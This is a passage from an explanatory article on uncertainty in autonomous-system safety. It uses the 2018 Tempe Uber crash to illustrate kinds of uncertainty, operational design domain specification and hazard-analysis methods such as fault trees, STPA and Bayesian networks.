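# Uncertainty in safe autonomous systems, from the operational domain to machine learning components

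## What kinds of uncertainty does an autonomous system face?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person directing each step. Driverless cars are the best-known example. Others include aircraft that taxi themselves and robots that share a factory floor with people. These machines have to act safely in places that their designers could not fully describe, using imperfect sensors and software that sometimes makes mistakes. Engineers build much of that software with machine learning, which means they train it on examples instead of writing rules for it. Safety engineers call the missing knowledge behind these problems "uncertainty". Knowledge can be missing in quite different places, as a fatal crash in Arizona showed in 2018.

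### The Tempe crash

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman, Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own log. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and doing 44 mph (71 km/h). From then on the labels came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The software classified her, and predicted her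 path, as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
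| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

Uber's software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the typical goal for that kind of object and the object's past positions. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, had the goal of driving along the lane, but Uber had provided no goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The software could still have extrapolated a crossing from Herzberg's measured speed, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever the label changed, so each new label in effect made her a new object with no history, and usually a stationary one.

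The software first computed a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from her, based on the logged speeds. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² (0.71 g), and stopping at that rate would have taken about 27 metres even if the brakes had taken effect immediately. Uber classed any situation that required harder braking as an emergency. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over, but it didn't warn the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, braking within the cap could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow the car to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown.

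The NTSB accepted that a pause of this kind can be reasonable in an unfinished system prone to false alarms, but objected that there were so few other safeguards. The Volvo had factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that the factory system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its estimate is generous, though a British test centre also got good results on a track with a dummy and a bicycle. The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

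Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash, and its supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras that monitored operators. Arizona did not require even a written statement of compliance from companies that tested with a person on board. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's own crossing and the state's insufficient supervision as contributing factors. The lecture slides *Safety assurance under uncertainty* (Burton, 2022) present the same findings as failures in four interacting layers: technical, human factors, management and governance. This fits the evidence better than any single cause, because a working factory brake, a watchful operator or better classification would probably have been enough on its own to prevent Herzberg's death that night.

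### From the sensor to the brake

Most autonomous vehicles process information in a chain, and the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual arrangement. Cameras, radar and lidar deliver raw measurements. Perception software turns these into a list of objects with labels and positions, and locates the vehicle itself. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Learned components can be used at several points in this chain, most often in perception.

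Uber's system had the same structure, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the investigation. Herzberg was within sensor range for more than five seconds before the crash. The perception stage kept changing its label for her, the prediction stage derived wrong paths from those labels, and the planning stage used those paths and found no conflict until it was nearly too late. The system reported no faults in its sensors or any other part during the trip, and every stage did what its designers had specified.

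That last fact puts the crash outside the older branch of automotive safety engineering, functional safety. ISO 26262 defines this as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, such as a chip failing or a program deviating from its specification. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually shortened to SOTIF, covers equipment that works as built but is still not good enough. It concerns the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". Some of these lie in the specification, such as Uber's failure to provide for people who cross between crosswalks. Others lie in performance, such as a classifier that cannot keep one label for an object it has detected. According to the standard's introduction, an acceptable level of safety requires controlling hazards from both failures and insufficiencies.

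An insufficiency can have no visible effect for years, until a triggering condition exposes it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In the Uber crash, it was a person walking a bicycle across the road between crosswalks, on a route the test fleet had already driven about 50,000 times. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, explain that engineers working under SOTIF try to leave as few triggering conditions undiscovered as they can, and to make the system safe against those they find. ISO published the first full edition of the SOTIF standard in June 2022, four years after the crash, and its status code has marked the standard for revision since October 2025.

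### Two planets and an unsuspected third

Discovering triggering conditions means searching for missing knowledge, and how to search depends on what kind is missing. Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, distinguish three kinds, using astronomy to illustrate them.

A modeller could use Newton's laws to describe a universe containing only two planets, each uniform enough to treat as a point. Each planet accelerates towards the other at *Gm*/*r*², where *m* is the other planet's mass, *r* the distance between them and *G* the gravitational constant. Given the starting positions and velocities, the equations yield every later position. The modeller could instead ignore the mechanics, repeatedly record where the planets are, and use those observations to estimate the probability of finding a planet in any given region.

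In the second model, a planet's position at a given moment is random. More observations make the estimated probabilities more accurate, but if a planet has a 30 per cent chance of being in some region, they don't change that chance. The randomness that remains under a given model, however much data anyone collects, is called **aleatory uncertainty** (often written "aleatoric" in machine learning papers).

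Equations that treat planets as points are slightly inaccurate because real planets are lumpy. A modeller who knew how the mass was distributed could reduce the error by integrating over it. The probabilistic model is also inexact, because frequencies in a finite record differ from the true probabilities, but the gap narrows as the record grows. Both are cases of **epistemic uncertainty**, a lack of knowledge about a model or its parameters that the modeller is aware of and can reduce with more data or analysis.

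**Ontological uncertainty** is the possibility that something relevant is missing from the model altogether. Suppose the planets start to depart from both predictions because of an unsuspected third planet. A finer integral or a longer record of the same kind won't help, and the modeller has to add the third planet to the model.

Earlier writers mostly used only the first two kinds. Gansch and Adee argue for the third, ontological uncertainty, because it calls for different remedies, though they concede that its border with epistemic uncertainty is blurred. As a rule of thumb, they relate epistemic uncertainty to a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty to its correctness, with the degree of surprise indicating the latter. They propose conditional entropy, *H*(*S* | *M*), as a formal measure of surprise. It is the information about the system *S* that is still missing given the model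 *M*. This is more useful as a definition than as a practical measure, because calculating it requires the full probability distribution of the system's behaviour, which the modeller does not have.

### Unknown to whom?

The two models describe the same planets, but the first is deterministic and the second is entirely probabilistic. Gansch and Adee conclude that determinism and probability are properties of the model as well as of the system. The modeller can therefore choose between them, except in systems where the theoretical limits of determinism have a large effect, as in quantum physics.

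Aleatory uncertainty is irreducible only for a given model and a given set of measurements. This is why the National Academies can advise engineers to look for its sources and see whether they can eliminate any, even though it is called irreducible. A better sensor or more careful labelling changes the model, and the system can then determine some of what had counted as chance. Some uncertainty remains, for example because a car's cameras cannot see around a corner.

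The Tempe crash is harder to assign to one of the three kinds of uncertainty than it first appears. For Uber's software, a pedestrian whose goal was to cross mid-block was like the third planet, something with no place in the model. But Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing a road mid-block, and their training covered the situation. Gansch and Adee distinguish the mental models held by an organisation's people from the codified models in its documents and programs. At Uber, the knowledge existed in the mental models but had not reached the codified ones. It is therefore worth asking whose model an event was missing from before calling it an "unknown unknown". If someone else in the organisation knew about it, the remedy is better communication, not more research.

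### Four ways of dealing with it

Gansch and Adee sort remedies for uncertainty into prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting, four categories they borrow from dependable computing, where engineers have long applied them to faults. The changes Uber made after the crash illustrate most of these categories.

*Prevention* avoids uncertainty by simplifying the architecture or narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Uber had allowed speeds up to 45 mph in any lighting in Tempe, so the crash there fell within the permitted conditions. When the company resumed public testing in December 2018, it limited the tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph (40 km/h).

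*Removal* means finding and reducing uncertainty, through analysis at design time and observation in the field at run time. Gansch and Adee give a small Bayesian network as an example of design-time analysis. Uber's revised software can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block and keeps an object's past positions when its label changes. Uber replayed the crash in simulation and reported that the new version would have recognised Herzberg at 88 metres and begun to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. This test provides little information about how the software would handle other unexpected situations, because Uber ran it itself on the one case it had every reason to get right.

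*Tolerance* means designing the system to cope with the uncertainty that remains, such as by using overlapping sensors or components that can report how uncertain they are. Uber, for example, changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. *Forecasting* means estimating how much uncertainty is left and how much will arise later. These estimates inform the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, and the decision to release a product.

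Gansch and Adee put prevention first, because uncertainty that never enters the system needs no further treatment. They also hold that prevention and removal cannot suffice on an open road, so some tolerance is always necessary. They are more pessimistic about ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in protection only against what they know, and they consider field observation a better remedy. The Tempe evidence suggests that this view is slightly too pessimistic. Volvo's braking system did not depend on Uber's list of pedestrian goals, and if the simulations are roughly right, it would have compensated for the gap in that list even if nobody had noticed it. A backup can protect against an omission in the main system as long as it does not share that omission. It is difficult to establish whether two systems differ in what they leave out, and Gansch and Adee do not try to do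 so in their scheme, which is a first proposal with one toy example.

### A car, a camera and a pedestrian

The three kinds describe what sort of knowledge is missing, but it also helps to know where the gap arises. Burton and Herd name three sources, adapted from an older scheme for human decision-making: the environment, the observations and the technical system. Other authors divide the subject differently. Burton's own slides from the year before listed five "locations" of uncertainty and complained that the field lacked common definitions. The shorter list is enough for most purposes.

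A car drives itself along a city street at 50 km/h. A forward camera feeds a pedestrian detector, a learned component that engineers trained on labelled images. If someone steps into the road, the car must brake in time. Its stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*,

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay between the person's appearance and the first braking, and *a* the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and the 7 m/s² of Uber's cap, the car needs about 21 metres. Every further second in which the detector wavers costs another 14.

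The environment contributes uncertainty because people on pavements are unpredictable and no list of what may turn up on a city street is ever complete. Observations contribute it because a camera has limited resolution and field of view, and a distant figure at dusk may be ambiguous to any observer. The technical system contributes it because the detector has to learn the concept "pedestrian" from examples. The camera supplies only pixel values, and Burton and Herd point out that the concept is on another level and can't be read from individual pixels. The National Academies list the ways this learning goes wrong: gaps in the training data, a bias towards common cases, labelling mistakes, and reliance on accidental clues (one system told bears from dogs by the snow in the background). They conclude that learned perception "will never be perfect" and that the rest of the design has to allow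 for this.

This example involves all three kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 30 of 1,000 independent test images, or 3 per cent. Under a model that consists of only this miss rate, nobody can predict which image the detector will miss next, and that uncertainty is aleatory. The rate itself is an estimate with a standard error of about half a percentage point. This uncertainty is epistemic, because testing on 100,000 images would reduce the error to about a twentieth of a point. The third kind arises if the test images include nobody on an electric scooter, because neither the miss rate nor its standard error then shows how the detector will respond to one. More images of the same kind would make the estimated rate more precise but would not fill this gap.

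Engineers meet these uncertainties in three layers of their work. The specification of operating conditions determines the streets, light and weather in which the car may drive. Analysts use system models to trace how a missed pedestrian leads to a collision and how likely that is. For the learned components, engineers have to judge how far to trust a detector's output on a particular image. A decision in one layer changes the demands on the others. If the specification limits the car to 30 km/h, its stopping distance falls from 21 metres to about 9, so the detector needs less than half the range.

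## How is the operating environment specified when it cannot be fully known?

Engineers begin by specifying a car's operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from SAE J3016, in which SAE International, an association of transport engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere). SAE defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". Examples include limits on geography and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. ISO publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which it lists as due for revision. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn et al., 2022) points out that the definition doesn't specify what an ODD must contain or how to argue that it is complete.

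An ODD describes the conditions the designers planned for, which may differ from those on the road. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), therefore uses separate terms for the conditions that actually occur. The *target operational domain* is the set of conditions where a company will deploy the system, and the *current operational domain* is the set around the vehicle at a given moment. For example, if a shuttle's ODD allows only light rain but its city also gets heavy rain, heavy rain is part of the target domain, and the shuttle leaves its ODD when heavy rain starts.

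ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain, and asks for an objectively defined boundary and fallback manoeuvres for when the vehicle crosses it. The standard is less clear about which domain should be larger. ISO expects the target domain to exceed the ODD in one paragraph and expects the reverse in another. The first is the usual case, while the second treats the target domain as a requirement, as a city buying a shuttle service would.

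### Attributes, units and ranges

The first edition of ISO 34503, published in August 2023, is still current. It arranges operating conditions in a tree with three main branches. Scenery elements are things with a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and school zones. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Each branch divides into finer attributes, and whoever writes the operational design domain (ODD) has to give an objective measurement for each attribute they use.

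An ODD that allows a broad attribute also allows everything in that category. For example, if it allows rainfall without a limit, it also allows cloudbursts. If a system can handle only light rain, its developer has to specify that limit, which ISO puts at less than 2.5 mm per hour. A developer can also make one attribute depend on another. In ISO's example, the maximum speed is 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.

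In April 2025, ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a machine-readable standard for specifying ODDs (ASAM, 2025). Engineers can write the same ODD as a spreadsheet, a structured text file or in ASAM's language for test scenarios, and convert between these formats. An earlier ASAM concept paper on the language proposed that numerical attributes must have units, unless they are pure ratios, and that every situation must fall either inside or outside the ODD. Engineers also choose whether an ODD is *permissive*, which allows whatever it does not mention, or *restrictive*, which excludes it. A blank permissive ODD would allow every lane width in the underlying list of attributes, even 1.5-metre lanes that no ordinary car could use.

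### Three gaps in a short ODD

For the city car with the pedestrian detector, a restrictive ODD could look like this. The limits are invented for illustration.

| Attribute | Unit | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | none | mapped urban streets |
| Rainfall | mm/h | 0 to 2.5 |
| Visibility in fog | m | 100 or more |
| Light at street level | lux | 50 or more (daylight and early dusk) |
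| Speed | km/h | 0 to 50 |

On a clear winter afternoon, the sun may shine straight into the camera, so that the detector can hardly make anything out. The car is still inside its ODD, because there is no rain or fog, there is plenty of light, and nobody listed the position of the sun. Restrictive mode helps only if the underlying taxonomy has an attribute for the sun's position, because the author must then decide which positions to permit. Without that attribute, the author gets no warning. ASAM therefore holds that an ODD can be complete only with respect to a taxonomy, and that no taxonomy is ever exhaustive. The resulting gap between the taxonomy and the real environment is ontological uncertainty.

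The rainfall limit has a different weakness, which is that somebody had to choose where to set it. The detector probably gets worse gradually as the rain gets heavier, rather than failing suddenly at 2.6 mm/h. ISO leaves the choice of limit to the manufacturer, who may add qualifiers such as "up to two minutes of heavy rain". More testing can reduce epistemic uncertainty about how performance declines, but it can't settle the limit by itself, because the choice also depends on how much risk is acceptable.

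Dangerous combinations of conditions are harder to spot. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian at 40 metres on a dry day, at 30 metres in either light rain or dusk, and at 24 metres in light rain at dusk, and that the car brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road and 4.5 m/s² on a wet one. With the same half-second delay as before, the car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road and 28 metres on a wet one. It can stop in time in daytime rain (28 metres against 30) and on a dry road at dusk (21 against 30), but not in rain at dusk (28 against 24), even though the ODD permits both the rain and the light level.

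A conditional limit of 40 km/h on the wet road solves this case, because the car then stops in about 19 metres. But the engineers have to know which combination to look for, and ten attributes with four bands each produce more than a million combinations.

### Starting from risk

One response is to let estimated risk determine where the limits go. In the patent text *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain*, the inventors complain that companies usually do the opposite. By their account, a company chooses an area for business reasons, tests there with safety drivers, and then claims the whole area as its ODD, however often the drivers had to intervene. (The inventors are selling an alternative, so this may be an unkind summary.)

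Their method divides a map into road segments and records how likely the car is to encounter each type of object on each segment. Developers run the driving system on data that represent the area under different environmental conditions, and estimate how often it fails to react properly. The risk of a route is then

*R* = Σ (*severity* × *exposure* × *likelihood of failure*),

summed over the types of object on the route. The ODD consists of the combinations of place and conditions for which even the riskiest route stays below a threshold.

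Suppose failing to react to a pedestrian has a severity of 100, and the car meets two pedestrians per trip on a shopping street and 0.1 on a ring road. If the likelihood of failure is 0.001 in dry weather and 0.003 in rain, the shopping street scores 0.2 when dry and 0.6 when wet, and the ring road scores 0.01 and 0.03. With a threshold of 0.5, the shopping street is excluded from the ODD whenever it rains, and the ring road stays in.

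This approach handles some combinations automatically and gives a reason for each limit, although choosing the threshold still requires judgement. It does not help with unlisted objects, because a type missing from the sum adds nothing to the estimated risk, which can therefore be lowest where the list is least complete.

### Grades and frequencies

Sharp limits cause problems when conditions change during a trip. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, an article from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, describes a car that follows another at a distance that is safe in dry weather. When rain begins, a different set of rules applies and the gap is too short, although neither car has done anything unusual. The following car can drop back, but this takes time. The article's method therefore checks whether the car could still avoid a collision if the one in front braked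 hard, and how long it needs to restore a safe gap. If either result fails its threshold, the car carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

*Fuzzy Interpretation of Operational Design Domains in Autonomous Driving* (Salvi, Weiß and colleagues, 2022) smooths out these changes. It divides the ODD into small fragments, called μODDs, and uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition can belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. Rain of 2 mm/h might belong to "light rain" to degree 0.6 and to "moderate rain" to degree 0.4. If light rain calls for a following distance of 30 metres and moderate rain for 50, the car could keep a weighted average of 38 metres and increase it as the rain gets heavier.

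In simulations of one car following another through changes of weather, the method reportedly improved utility without endangering safety. This is encouraging, but it covers only one manoeuvre in simulation. Degrees of membership are also easy to mistake for probabilities. A degree of 0.6 does not mean a 60 per cent chance, so multiplying it by severity does not give a risk. Even with graded membership, the operating domain still needs an outer boundary at which the car stops driving.

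Risk can be calculated if the frequency of each operating condition is known. ASAM's concept paper proposed optional qualifiers for probability and uncertainty, and its intended uses include measuring how often a vehicle is exposed to particular conditions. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in dry weather and 5 per cent in light rain. In a city where it rains during 2 per cent of driving hours, the overall miss rate is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08 per cent, if pedestrians are equally common in both kinds of weather. In a city where it rains 30 per cent of the time, the rate is 2.2 per cent, about twice as high, even if the car has the same operational design domain (ODD) in both cities.

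Frequencies describe aleatory uncertainty about which permitted conditions will occur. The frequencies are estimates, and they are least certain for rare conditions, which may be the dangerous ones.

### Learning the permitted region from data

If experts can't foresee all the relevant combinations, records of past operation may contain them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as a point *x*ᵢ in a space with one dimension per attribute. They place a bell-shaped function on every point:

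*α*ᵢ(*x*) = exp(−½ (*x* − *x*ᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (*x* − *x*ᵢ)).

Its value is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance, and the matrix Σᵢ sets how quickly it falls in each dimension. The method then combines the functions into one score, called the affinity:

*α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏ (1 − *α*ᵢ(*x*)).

Two recorded points that each contribute 0.5 give an affinity of 0.75. A new condition counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold *ζ*.

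The method sets the widths from the typical distance between neighbouring points, so functions in well-covered areas are wide enough to bridge the gaps, while those on isolated points are narrower. To set *ζ*, the developers hold back some valid records and choose what share of future valid records they are willing to exclude wrongly, for example 10 per cent. If they also have records of conditions known to lie outside the ODD, the method narrows the functions that contribute most at those points until the affinity there is low enough.

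The team first tested the method on artificial regions whose true shape they knew, comparing it with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. On a banana-shaped region, the new method's overlap with the truth (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.775, against 0.338 for the hull. On a ring, the new method scored 0.892 and the hull 0.898, although the hull filled in the hole. The best of several standard statistical methods separated inside from outside points about as well as the new one. The main argument for the new method is therefore that the same data always yield the same region, whatever their order, which suits certification.

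The team also tested the method on aviation data for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system under development for aircraft. They built one region for its preliminary vertical component from 622,110 recorded states and another for its preliminary horizontal component from 385,925, then checked them with a million test points against an ODD that was already known. More than 99 per cent of the points the method accepted were inside the known ODD. With the threshold set for 10 per cent wrongful exclusion, however, it accepted only 59 per cent of the valid points for the vertical component and 46 per cent for the horizontal one. The 10 per cent target applies to new data from the same source as the records, and the test points also covered areas that the recorded flights had rarely or never visited.

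In another test, the team removed part of the vertical component's domain and measured how often each method wrongly accepted points from the removed part. The convex hull accepted 54.7 per cent of these points. The new method accepted 4.2 per cent, or 0.55 per cent when it was given examples of excluded points.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a learned region reflects where data are dense, which need not be where operation is safe. If the recorded drivers regularly go too fast in fog, the ODD will include fast driving in fog. The team did not test the method with mislabelled records or with conditions that change after development. The method was also sensitive to its settings when data were sparse. On an artificial five-dimensional region, with a fixed threshold, the overlap between the learned and true regions was at most 0.029 with the default width rule and up to 0.591 with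 another. A city ODD can easily have more than five attributes. People must also still choose the dimensions, and if the records omit the sun's position, the method can't identify low sun as a problem.

In *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features*, Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2024) look for the conditions in which a feature meets its requirements, which is closer to what an operational design domain (ODD) should describe. They report that applying their method to a lane-change assistant improved what they call scalability by 55 per cent, which allowed them to use the assistant in a broader ODD.

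The collision-avoidance system also shows how an ODD in the air differs from one on the road. It works with a few physical quantities, such as relative altitude and climb rate, whose permitted ranges engineers can state in advance. The city car must apply its ODD to scenes where what matters may be a person half hidden behind a van. The aircraft has the harder problem once it leaves its domain, because it cannot stop in flight, whereas SAE's usual end point for a road vehicle is a stable, stopped condition.

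### Does a narrower domain mean less uncertainty?

When developers can't show that a vehicle is safe in the conditions they have defined, they can remove some of those conditions. The University of York's guidance *Defining the operating environment* recommends considering this, and Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* is subtitled "Narrow frame provides safety". Narrowing the domain can help because a lower top speed shortens the city car's stopping distance, and the same number of test drives covers each remaining condition more thoroughly.

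How much a restriction helps depends largely on who controls the attribute. The car sets its own speed, and its operator chooses the streets and hours of service. When Uber restricted its tests to a short loop at low speed after the Tempe crash, it could enforce both limits itself. Nobody controls the rain or where people cross the road. If developers remove heavy rain from the ODD, a car that is already driving when a downpour begins must detect it and reach a safe state in the conditions they excluded. SAE's definitions allow a system to operate temporarily outside its ODD during a fallback. The developers therefore still need evidence about how the car behaves in heavy rain, at least for the time it takes to pull over.

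Tighter limits can also make a vehicle cross its ODD boundary more often. Suppose it rains on 150 days a year, but heavily on only 20. A car restricted to dry weather reaches its boundary at least 150 times a year if it operates daily, and a car that tolerates light rain reaches it about 20 times. If the rain detector misses one crossing in a hundred, the first car leaves its ODD unnoticed about 1.5 times a year and the second about 0.2 times. The stricter rule is therefore not automatically safer, though neither is the looser one, because the second car needs a detector that works in light rain. ISO wants the vehicle to forecast an approaching boundary early enough to respond, but ISO 34503 sets no monitoring requirements.

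The restriction also makes the system less useful, by an amount that depends on how often the excluded conditions occur. A ban on driving in rain removes 2 per cent of the operator's hours in the drier of the two cities above and 30 per cent in the wetter one, where the pressure to relax the rule will be much greater.

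## How do hazard analyses represent uncertainty?

The city car can miss a pedestrian even when its operational design domain permits the street and the weather. Engineers use hazard analysis to work out how such a miss could lead to a collision and, if possible, how often it would. They do most of this at design time with diagrams, and the type of diagram determines which kinds of uncertainty they can represent.

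### Fault trees

Bell Laboratories introduced fault tree analysis in 1962 and Boeing developed it into a practical tool for aerospace, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a paper that tests language models on fault trees. The analyst starts with the outcome to avoid, called the top event, and works down through its possible causes to basic events, which the analysis does not break down further. Gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the gate's inputs happen, while an OR gate needs just one. In the formal definition in *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025), every basic event has the value 1 (failed) or 0 (working), and these values determine whether the system fails.

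Suppose the city car also has a radar that can trigger the brakes. The car fails to brake for a pedestrian if the brakes are broken, or if the camera detector and the radar both miss the person. Suppose the camera misses 3 per cent of pedestrians, the radar misses 5 per cent, and the brakes fail 0.01 per cent of the time. The AND gate multiplies the two miss rates to give 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.15 per cent, and the OR gate includes brake failure, which raises the total to about 0.16 per cent.

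That multiplication assumes that the two misses are independent, but in dense traffic other vehicles may hide a person from both sensors. Suppose traffic is dense 10 per cent of the time, the camera misses 21 per cent of pedestrians in dense traffic and 1 per cent otherwise, and the radar misses 32 per cent in dense traffic and 2 per cent otherwise. The averages are still 3 and 5 per cent, but both sensors miss the same person in 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.21 × 0.32 = 0.69 per cent of cases, more than four times the tree's figure.

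The analyst can add dense traffic as a basic event that feeds both branches, but a basic event and its effect can only be true or false. Dense traffic makes a miss more likely but not certain, and there is no exact point at which traffic becomes dense. Gansch and Adee make this objection to fault trees in general. They add that the method's focus on failures makes it hard to account for human factors or the ordinary performance of a working part. Probabilistic extensions exist, but they argue that these still can't express all the dependencies in a complex system.

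### A detector that either fails or doesn't

A fault tree can include a learned detector if engineers define the detector's failure carefully enough. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A neural network looks for the sign in 12 successive camera images, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The basic event is that a sign was present and the software did not confirm it, which is either true or false for each approach. The fault tree allows this event a probability of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

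If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images, the probability of no confirmation is that of seven or more misses:

*P* = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* = 7 to 12.

This stays within the budget up to *p* ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 0.5 in 10,000. By this calculation, a network that is wrong in one image out of ten is therefore good enough. He also estimates that measuring the miss rate closely enough takes 26,393 independent samples from a representative distribution.

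Pai treats a trained network's failure probability as the combined probability of all the images that the network gets wrong. The randomness comes from which images the aircraft encounters, since a network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image.

The independence assumption is weak because the 12 images show the same sign within a few seconds, often in the same light and through the same dirt on the lens. If glare hid the sign throughout one approach in a thousand, the system would miss at least 10 signs in 10,000, five times its budget, although the miss rate per image would rise only from 10 to 10.09 per cent. The budget is this large because the pilots are still the main safeguard and the safety assessment rates the loss of a warning as minor. A pedestrian detector in a driverless car would have a much smaller budget.

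### Unsafe commands from working parts

A tree of component failures would have left out most of what went wrong in Tempe, because every part of Uber's system worked as designed. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can identify hazards even when no component fails. It builds on an accident model, published by the engineer Nancy Leveson in 2004, that treats safety as a control problem. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and map who controls what. In Tempe, the software and the operator could both apply the brakes, and Uber's supervisors were responsible for the operator. For each command, the analysts ask whether it would be unsafe to withhold it, give it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for reasons why a controller might do any of these unsafe things.

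"The software brakes too late for a person in the road" is an unsafe control action of this kind. One possible cause is the one-second delay that Uber deliberately built in. Another unsafe control action is "the operator does not brake", and one cause is that the software gave no warning when the delay began. An analyst could have found both causes in the design documents, although this is easier to see after the crash. Someone doing the analysis in 2017 would still have had to think of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

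Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) note in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that the SOTIF standard recommends exploratory methods such as STPA when engineers don't sufficiently understand how a system interacts with its surroundings. They add that, to their knowledge, STPA cannot quantify those interactions. An analysis may list hundreds of unsafe control actions without showing which are likely. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) lists STPA for identifying unsafe actions and their causes, and Bayesian networks for quantifying uncertainty. It concludes that developers need to combine several methods.

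### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, which run from "parents" to the "children" that depend on them and never form a loop. Each variable has a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of the matching table entries:

*P*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = ∏ *P*(*X*ᵢ | parents of *X*ᵢ).

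Traffic can now be low, average or high, and high traffic can raise the miss rate by any amount. The analyst can also calculate backwards from a missed object to its probable causes.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) models the same perception system as a fault tree and as a causal Bayesian network. The system has two sensors and rarely misses an object unless both do. Removing dense traffic eliminates misses in the fault tree, where the second sensor never fails without it, but reduces them only by a factor of 3.6 in the network. Gansch and colleagues describe the differences between the two models as slight, which is fair for some of their measures but not for this one. The network also includes the possibility that traffic hides objects from the first sensor. Heavy occlusion and dense traffic together make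 a miss 32 times as likely as when neither is present, compared with about 4 times for heavy occlusion alone and 10 times for dense traffic alone. The probabilities do not come from a real system, so these figures illustrate the methods and are not evidence about actual sensors.

A smaller example in the same paper shows why the direction of the arrows matters. A camera's detector misses 5.5 per cent of objects overall but only 4.8 per cent of brightly lit ones. An engineer might conclude that brightening the images would help. But bright objects are mostly seen on sunny days, when the detector does better anyway. If every object were bright and the weather stayed as it was (60 per cent sun, 30 per cent rain, 10 per cent snow), the miss rate would be

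0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 10.5 = 5.85 per cent.

Brightening the images in preprocessing therefore makes the detector slightly worse, at 5.66 per cent, while shifting them towards medium brightness improves it to 5.39 per cent. To predict these effects correctly, analysts have to draw the arrows from cause to effect and calculate what happens when they set a variable, which can differ from what happens when they only observe it.

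### Neither car nor pedestrian

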